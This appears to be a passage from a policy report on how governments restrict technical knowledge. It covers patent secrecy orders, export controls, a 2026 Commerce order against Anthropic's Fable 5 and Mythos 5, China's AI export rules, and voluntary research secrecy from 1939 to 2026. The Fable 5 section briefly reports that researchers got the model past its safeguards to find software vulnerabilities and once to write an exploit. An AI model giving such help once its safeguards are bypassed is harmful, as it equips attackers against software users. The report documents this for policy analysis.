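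In July 2007, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, applied to patent a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. The government put their work under two secrecy orders, and according to their lawyer, the FBI visited their home to warn them not to talk about it. They spent about five years asking the agencies for relief. In 2014 they sued the Air Force and the Defense Department for compensation and argued that the orders violated their right to free speech.

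By the time the judge considered the speech claim, the government had lifted the orders. The Air Force argued that the couple therefore had no standing to seek a ruling against them, and in 2015 the court agreed. The case ended in a $63,000 settlement, without a ruling on whether the orders were lawful. Wellerstein described it as a rare instance of a private inventor getting any money at all, though the sum was small for seven or eight years' work on a patent.

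Suing while the order is still in force avoids the standing problem, but the evidence is then still secret. In 1958 a federal appeals court held that Otto Halpern, who had invented a way to evade radar, could have a closed trial if it posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets. The government can still invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can end a case. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the privilege ended a recent patent suit over software for identifying objects, although that case did not involve a secrecy order.

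### Other countries

Britain's system is the closest to the American one. Section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office restrict an application that contains a type of information the government has listed as potentially harmful to national security. A minister must reconsider the restriction within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. An inventor who suffers hardship may receive a payment, but only if ministers and the Treasury think it reasonable. Unlike the American Act, the British law also covers information that might endanger public safety. This could matter for inventions that officials fear criminals could use, even if the military has no interest in them. The two countries cooperate on patent secrecy, and Nestor notes that an inventor under a Type 1 order can also apply in Britain.

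Japan had no comparable system for decades, until the patent provisions of its Economic Security Promotion Act took effect in May 2024. The government publishes the technical fields it screens for, so Japanese inventors get much of the notice that Nestor wants for Americans. It also warns applicants before imposing secrecy, and they can withdraw their applications to avoid it. Applicants who go ahead face stricter rules than in the United States, because they need permission to use the invention as well as to disclose it.

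China's Patent Law requires a secrecy review before anyone applies abroad for a patent on an invention made in China. An inventor who skips the review cannot get a Chinese patent for that invention. China can also grant a patent and keep it secret, whereas the United States withholds the patent until the secrecy order ends. A separate Chinese office handles secret patents for defense inventions.

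### What the Act can reach in AI

The radar engineer could have avoided all of this by not applying for a patent, which Inventors Digest calls the only way to avoid the risk. Any AI company can do the same by keeping its methods as trade secrets. Nuclear inventors have a duty to report, but the Invention Secrecy Act imposes no such duty.

AI companies have reasons besides secrecy orders to avoid applying for patents. A patent on a training method would show rivals how the method works, and it would be hard to prove that a rival was using it inside its own data center. The possibility of a secrecy order makes patents a little less attractive, especially for inventions that would interest the Defense Department.

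Some AI research does reach the patent office. Google filed its first application on the transformer in May 2017, about three weeks before it published the paper. Screeners would have had only those weeks to recognize the importance of a new method for translating text, because a secrecy order is pointless once the invention is public. The director of the National Security Agency said in 1979 of an inventor who had applied for a patent that publishing in a journal instead would have left "no question of a secrecy order". American law also lets inventors apply up to a year after publishing, which Nestor worries weakens the Act. This loophole is probably smaller for large companies, because publishing first can prevent them from getting patents in China and much of Europe.

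Even if the government imposed a secrecy order on a training method, the company could keep using the method and sell access to the resulting model without revealing how it was trained. The company would mainly lose the patent and the freedom to publish. But it would also need permission to explain the method to newly hired engineers, which might hurt it more than either of those losses.

The Act is poorly suited to most of the other things an AI company might have to keep secret. A patent application describes a method and would not normally include a model's weights, and a test result is not an invention. The Act is better suited to discoveries that AI makes in other fields, such as a new explosive, if the company tries to patent them.

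The patent office counts secrecy orders by agency and type, not by technology, so its figures don't show how many concern AI. If any such orders exist, they most likely cover work done under military contracts, since most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to pay for. The patent office does not show defense agencies applications for inventions made outside the United States, so work done at Google DeepMind's London headquarters would come under the British rules first. To bring privately developed training methods within the Act, Congress would have to make companies report them, and officials would have to spend more than two minutes reading each report.

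## Export controls on technical knowledge

A company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, but export controls apply to technical knowledge whether or not anyone has filed an application. They also depend on the nationality of the person who receives the information, which hardly matters to nuclear or patent secrecy.

### How telling becomes exporting

US export law has long covered information as well as goods, because a rival that knows how to build a machine does not need to buy one. The main statute today is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly concern products with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for weapons. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026),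 a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the Act's definition of "technology" as "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. This definition covers blueprints and can also cover spoken explanations.

A US company that wants to share an unpublished process for coating jet turbine blades would first look for it on the Commerce Control List, which describes each controlled item and gives the reasons for the control. The company would then check whether those reasons apply to the recipient's country. It could probably share the process with a Canadian engineer without a license but would need one to share it with a Chinese engineer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) consults other departments about license applications and can refuse a license or attach conditions to it. Technology that is not on the list normally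 needs no license unless it is going to an embargoed country or a forbidden user, or is meant for a forbidden use.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as an export to that person's home country even if it happens inside the United States, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule. It therefore restricts sharing controlled technology with a Chinese engineer on a work visa, but not with one who has a green card.

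A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The State Department's weapons rules work similarly, and the best-known prosecution of an academic was brought under them. J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with technical data from an Air Force drone project.

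BIS can also impose controls at short notice. In January 2020 it used a temporary category, meant for new items not yet on the main list, to control neural-network software that picks out objects in satellite images. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government does not publish these letters, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

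### Why publishing a method usually frees it

The regulations do not cover published information, so publishing generally requires no license. Published information is roughly anything the public can get and is free to share, including journals, open conferences and public websites. An author may also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign reviewers if the aim is to publish it. Encryption software, however, has special rules, over which the government fought several court cases in the 1990s.

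A second exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies even before the results are published, so a professor can discuss them with foreign students while the work is still going on. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons, although a sponsor may briefly check a paper for its own confidential information. The exemption also doesn't cover everything researchers use in their work. A foreign student might be free to learn a laboratory's findings but still need a license to read the confidential manual for its equipment.

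Under the exemptions, a person may need a license to share technical knowledge privately with one foreigner but not to publish it for everyone. Suppose Commerce added a method of training AI models to the control list. The engineer who discovered the method could post it online for anyone in Beijing or Moscow to read. But if the employer kept it as a trade secret, the engineer would need a license to explain it to a Chinese colleague at the next desk.

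This is less perverse than it sounds if the purpose is to preserve a commercial and military lead, since companies usually want to protect their most valuable know-how anyway. However, it makes export control a poor substitute for a secrecy law, which most needs to stop researchers who want to publish. Export control has little power over them.

The export control list currently has no general entry for methods of training language models, so an American company can normally explain such a method to its Chinese employees without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require one by adding an entry or sending a letter.

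### Directive 189

The exemption for fundamental research has a counterpart in presidential policy. In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from universities and conferences. In 1982, researchers withdrew about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded the same year that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the damaging leakage.

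President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 in September 1985. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories, the government should use classification. Agencies should decide whether to classify a project before they fund it, and they should not create a category of research that is unclassified but that scientists may not discuss.

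The directive still appears to be in force. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that it remained in effect, the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010, and there is no public sign that a later President has revoked it. But it is only a policy, so a President could replace it without asking Congress. It makes an exception for restrictions set by statute, so export law still applies. An agency can also avoid it by writing a publication restriction into a contract. If the university signs, the work no longer counts as fundamental research.

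The directive protects a university group that studies neural networks with a federal grant, but it gives AI companies almost no protection because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, which is most of what the leading AI companies do. The government usually cannot classify this proprietary research, so export controls are the most readily available federal means of restricting a private AI company's know-how.

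### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration tried to use export controls to govern advanced AI in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the control on weights applied only to certain closed models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. This control did not cover the methods used to produce the weights, so it did not apply to what an engineer remembered about how to train the model.

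Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, a year after Commerce had stopped applying it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Commerce formally removed the control on weights only on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Some later accounts treat the May 2025 announcement, or even the inauguration, as the end of the rule. Rozenshtein, for example, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that President Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office.

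When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, its regulations contained a control on the weights of advanced AI models, but it relied on other powers. That control would not have achieved much, because Anthropic's customers send questions to a model on the company's computers and never receive the weights.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

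On June 12, ten days after Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. The company now needed a license to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement also covered its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. On its face, the order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

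The government's stated reason was foreign espionage. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter cited the risk of military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia exploiting the models. Rozenshtein summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown that users could defeat Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable.

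Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later tested other models on the same material and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it. One was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so if the test was sound, China already had this particular capability and there was no point in withholding it.

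Requiring a license for foreigners was also a poor fit for the reported problem. If users could trick Fable 5 into helping with cyberattacks, American criminals could do it as easily as Russian spies, and the requirement would not stop the Americans. The order led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone only because the company could not tell which users were foreign.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed under control until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. His public explanation was that Commerce had worked closely with Anthropic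 over two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious failures in its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear how much of this was a condition of release, since some of the promises extended work already under way. But Lutnick's use of the word "approve" is revealing, because the commercial product officially needed no approval. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but argued that this power should come from a statute, with a fair and transparent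 process.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce cited two legal grounds in the June 12 letter. One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about that risk. But it found no precedent for using those grounds to require a license for every foreign person regardless of country. It is hard to see how a risk from Russian military intelligence justifies cutting off a civilian in Canada.

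The legal case depends on what Commerce was trying to control. Commerce could most easily defend treating the weights as controlled technology, because anyone who has them can run the model. Employees who work directly with the weights could well be receiving technology in the legal sense, so a narrower order covering Anthropic's foreign staff might have held up legally. But Rozenshtein points out that such an order might exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, and over time would make it harder for US companies to recruit abroad.

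Ordinary use of an AI model is much harder to classify as an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Its 2016 rules also distinguish revealing a technology from giving someone potential access to it. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this reasoning to Fable, whose users see the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill has not become law, and Congress would probably not need it if BIS already had this power.

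Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of this. But in a similar case, the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can sometimes work backward from the program to its source code. Commerce could also argue that some answers are technology in their own right, for instance if they contain information necessary for building controlled hacking tools. That might support blocking those answers, but the letter did not identify any such tools, and it covered the whole model.

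The essay also suggests that the exemption for published software might have covered Anthropic, because Fable was so widely available. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic had let the public use the model without giving anyone a copy. Publishing the weights would have made the argument much stronger, so the law creates a strange incentive to release the weights of even a dangerous model.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

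The department still takes a broad view of exports. On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It requires suppliers to get a license before sending chips to any data center that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. The rule controls the hardware used to train AI models, and the use of that hardware, rather than knowledge. It also repealed the control on model weights, which was the government's only standing control on the models themselves.

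### China's draft list and travel limits

China has come closer than the United States to controlling the know-how behind AI. On October 16, 2026, its government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its catalogue of exports that it bans or licenses. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes license requirements for the weights, source code, design and training techniques of leading models. The American rule of 2025 covered only the weights.

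In ChinaTalk's reading, a model comes under the licensing rules if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- 10^26 computing operations in training, the same figure as in the 2025 American rule;
- two trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by October 20, and that four had passed the second. The third could cover many more, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply only to models trained on "important data", a category that China's internet regulator defines broadly. A few technologies could not be exported even with a license. Global Times' *China adds 40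 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that this proposed ban would include the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data.

The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or academic papers have already made public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who also promised automatic licenses for exports that involve open-source development, which could go ahead once the exporter had registered them. In the United States, publishing a method generally exempts it from export controls, with no need to tell the government first, but a company in China that is about to release a powerful new model may have to register the release because the technology is not yet public. Registration would be a light burden if the license is automatic, but it would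 give officials a list of coming releases and a chance to change their minds. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

The Chinese draft is more permissive about remote use than the American order of June. Foreigners could still use a covered model through an app or website without an export license. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, though automatic licenses could be available if the Chinese company owned the servers. The Chinese rule is easier to apply than Commerce's because it depends on where the model is rather than who is using it.

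Some of China's restrictions took effect immediately. Since October 16, exporters have had to register any transfer of the listed technologies, including sales of intellectual property and deals that put a Chinese owner under foreign control. Beijing made Meta undo a similar takeover, its purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it.

China also restricts the people who have the knowledge. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that the government has limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since earlier in 2026, and that by September the spouses and children of certain executives needed approval even for short trips. Separate rules from September 15 allow exit bans on people whom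 officials consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

China's limits on engineers' travel can protect knowledge that a license rule easily misses, such as an engineer's memory of which experiments failed. The American deemed-export rule targets the same kind of knowledge, but it restricts what a foreign colleague may learn and leaves the American engineer free to travel. China's approach could also drive away the people it is meant to keep. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to stop.

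## Secrecy agreed between researchers and government

Researchers have sometimes agreed to keep results secret when no law required it, either on their own initiative or because officials asked. Such agreements matter for AI because most secrecy laws do not cover what a private company discovers with its own money. An agreement can cover these discoveries and take effect within days, but nobody can enforce it against a researcher who decides to publish.

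### The physicists' silence of 1939 and 1940

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. By the following March, physicists had found that each split, or fission, releases two or three neutrons, which can split more atoms. Many realized that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and from February 1939 he asked American, British and French colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. Quist describes the plan they discussed, in which authors would submit papers as usual, to record who had made each discovery first, but would ask the journals to delay publication.

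Most of the American and British physicists liked the idea, and the editors of the main journals agreed to it. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris did not join, which Quist attributes mainly to poor communication. In April 1939 the group published its estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and within days German physicists wrote to their government about uranium. The plan lapsed for the rest of the year.

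The US government showed little interest in secrecy at this stage. When the scientists raised the matter with a federal uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer told them to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. The physicist Gregory Breit then organized prepublication review. From June 1940, a committee under the National Research Council, a private scientific body, read papers on fission before publication and sent the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Authors would eventually get their papers published with the original dates, so they lost little credit by cooperating.

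The review came slightly too late for one important paper, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson's report of their discovery of element 93, which decays into plutonium. The *Physical Review* printed it that same month, and British scientists complained.

Quist thinks the most important result the physicists withheld was a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson made the measurement at Columbia in the spring of 1940. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. Szilard, who had already held back his own paper on a uranium-graphite reactor, persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish. German physicists measured carbon too, got a figure that was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist suggests that the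 German program might have gone very differently if its physicists had seen the American result.

Historians have since complicated this story. The German figure came from Walther Bothe in January 1941. Impurities in his graphite, such as boron, most likely explain it, since even a tiny amount of boron absorbs many neutrons. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), argues that the German army's weapons office learned of this problem from another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle. It then rejected graphite, largely because sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much, while heavy water was available from occupied Norway. Not everyone accepts this account, and in 2000 the physicist Hans Bethe still blamed Bothe's error.

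If Walker is right, the American measurement might still have persuaded the German army to pay for purer graphite, so withholding it was sensible and may have helped. Withholding it is much less likely to have prevented a German bomb, because by early 1942 the army had concluded that nuclear weapons would not arrive in time to affect the war and had given up its leading role in the project.

The evidence that secrecy hindered Germany is even weaker in the other famous case. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper on making plutonium in a reactor, but in July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had reached roughly the same idea independently, told the German army that a reactor could produce a new explosive element.

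Turner's paper did not appear until 1946, long after an official system had replaced the voluntary one. In August 1940, a new federal research council adopted military classification procedures and required chief investigators to sign secrecy pledges. The scientists' own arrangement had worked for only a few months, but the missing papers later helped a Soviet physicist guess that the Americans were working on a bomb.

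### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The physicists had to persuade an indifferent government that their work was dangerous, but in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, the government was the one that wanted secrecy. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had faced hardly any competition from universities before the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a paper on public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

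The NSA had already reached one quiet agreement with a company by that time. By 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the federal Data Encryption Standard had discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret, because it would work against many other ciphers and the United States would lose an advantage over other countries if IBM published it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed this history in 1994.

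The secret lasted about 16 years, much longer than the physicists managed. Conditions were unusually favorable, because a single employer, IBM, held the secret and had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But IBM could not explain its design choices without revealing the technique, so outside experts spent years suspecting that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher. The agency had helped to make the cipher stronger, at least against this technique.

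University researchers were less cooperative. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who claimed to be writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that publishing work on cryptography could violate weapons export rules. The society held its upcoming conference at Cornell anyway, but Stanford's lawyers worried about the legal risk to graduate students, so Hellman presented two students' work for them.

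The NSA then tried to compel secrecy. In April 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders, at the agency's request, on two applications for encryption devices. One came from George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee whose research was federally funded. The other came from Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in and around Seattle, who had developed a voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios with their own money. Davida and Nicolai complained publicly, and Davida's chancellor took up his case as a matter of academic freedom. The patent office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

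The reversals showed that a secrecy order is much easier to impose on an inventor who stays quiet. The NSA could use secrecy orders against almost any patent application, but it couldn't easily defend doing so when a professor had the support of his university and the press. It also had no comparable power over journal articles. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, said he would have liked authority over cryptography similar to the Energy Department's authority over nuclear research. Congress never granted it, and Inman proposed a dialogue with universities instead.

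The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts before publication, and the agency would promptly identify anything it wanted removed and explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. If the author and the agency disagreed, either could take the dispute to a five-member committee, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee's advice would not be binding, so the author could still publish against its recommendation.

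Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would damage research and that the NSA had not shown a need for them. A more modest criticism, that the scheme would make little difference, proved mostly right. Some authors submitted papers, the NSA seldom objected, and many cryptographers ignored the arrangement. Open research kept growing, and public-key methods now protect most of the internet.

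When the NSA did object, whether a paper stayed secret could depend on who else had a copy. In 1989 Xerox voluntarily submitted a paper on two new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked Xerox not to publish, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But a reviewer who had made no such agreement passed the paper to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, who put it on the internet.

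### The H5N1 papers

The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 began after the researchers had submitted their papers to journals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread between mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both projects. Fouchier's paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

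US officials referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed this on as a request, and neither it nor the board ordered the journals to comply. The editors were willing to hold the papers, but they wanted the government to set up a way for health officials and scientists with a legitimate need to see the omitted details.

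Nobody managed in time to create a system for giving the details to selected scientists around the world while keeping them from everyone else. This was partly because the details were unclassified, and freedom of information law and export rules made it hard to share them selectively. President Reagan's 1985 directive had warned agencies against this kind of partial secrecy, and the NIH had funded the work as ordinary open science. By the time officials wanted to restrict the results, two laboratories, two journals and their reviewers had them, and Fouchier had described the work at a conference.

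In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group made up largely of flu experts, most of whom favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Its members had heard new information about the risks and benefits, and the researchers had clarified points that had made the work sound more alarming than it was. One of the dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the methods stayed out of print for about half a year after the board's first recommendation.

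The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export license to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the license requirement in 2013, and an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether the government had been right. One of the two papers therefore came under a binding European export rule, unrelated to the American board, although people usually remember the case as an argument about voluntary restraint.

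A separate agreement to pause experiments of this type lasted longer. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, which they extended until January 2013. In March 2012, the US government also began requiring agencies to look for dangerous research among the projects they funded. The requirement addressed the main failure in the H5N1 case, which was that nobody had considered secrecy until the work was finished.

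### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In the most recent case, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026 that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and kept the methods secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been holding private talks since the summer. Google also took part to a lesser extent.

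The matter became public within about ten days. The newsletter thezvi gives a detailed timeline of the first part:

- **November 25:** Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote of being virtually certain that AI companies were sitting on major cryptographic discoveries. Rumors spread over the following days.
- **November 29:** Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who claimed to have seen a briefing on a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted its title in scrambled form. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning.
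- **November 30:** Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.
- **December 2:** The NSA warned about separate, unpublished discoveries, and also issued a joint statement with two other federal bodies. Eight large technology companies supported the government's advice that evening.
- **December 3:** The *Financial Times* reported that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.
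- **December 5:** OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement.

The two official statements of December 2 give rather different impressions. In its own announcement, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and CISA (the agency that protects the country's computer infrastructure) said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* notes that the joint statement does not identify the affected systems.

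The statements are compatible because different people were supposed to act on them. The NSA was mainly addressing people who run the government's most sensitive networks. Foreign spies may already be storing encrypted messages from those networks in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still matters if the messages must stay secret for decades. It matters much less to someone buying groceries online. Still, a reader who saw only one of the statements could easily have become too frightened or too relaxed, and because of the secrecy, outside experts could not say which was closer to the truth. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid.

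Anthropic handled its lattice papers differently. It showed drafts to the US government and more than 20 outside cryptographers, then published what it considered the most important papers with full proofs, so that others could test them. The main result was a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer and would beat existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic took a similar approach with an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company gave the attack to HAWK's designers in June and later released it publicly, after sharing advance copies of its research with government and industry.

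Unlike the published result, the withheld findings affect cryptography already in use. A US official confirmed that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Publishing an impractical attack lets cryptographers check it and improve future standards at little risk, whereas publishing a weakness in a deployed system could help attackers before defenders have had time to replace the system. It is sensible to treat the two differently, although the brief secrecy around the lattice papers had drawbacks too. One critic quoted by thezvi blamed the weeks of silence for a panic over a result that turned out to be harmless.

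In the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They described "close consultation" with the government "on what to disclose and when." Without the dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the government knew about the weaknesses before it warned anyone. People outside the two companies and the NSA now also know something about the findings. WPXI reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing but could not yet give all the details.

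Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays the newspaper's claim that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. This would restrict the research itself, which the NSA never achieved with academics in the 1980s, as well as its publication. Faisal also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's research chief had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. These details are second-hand and come from unnamed sources, but VandeHei independently reports that the administration asked for a pause.

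It is unclear whether the companies complied, and VandeHei could not establish that all of them had. An AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), concludes from the joint statement that they appeared to be continuing their tests. The story attributes a line about slowing legitimate research to the companies, but they were citing an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. The companies did write, in the present tense, that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which is consistent with either continuing as before or pausing the most dangerous work.

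No public evidence shows that a legal order applied to the findings. The companies described reporting and consultation, and both news accounts of the pause describe a request. The government could classify its own analysis of the weaknesses, but probably not discoveries that the companies made with their own models and money. A secrecy order would require a patent application, and nobody has mentioned one. An export control letter like the one Anthropic received in June is harder to rule out, because it need not become public.

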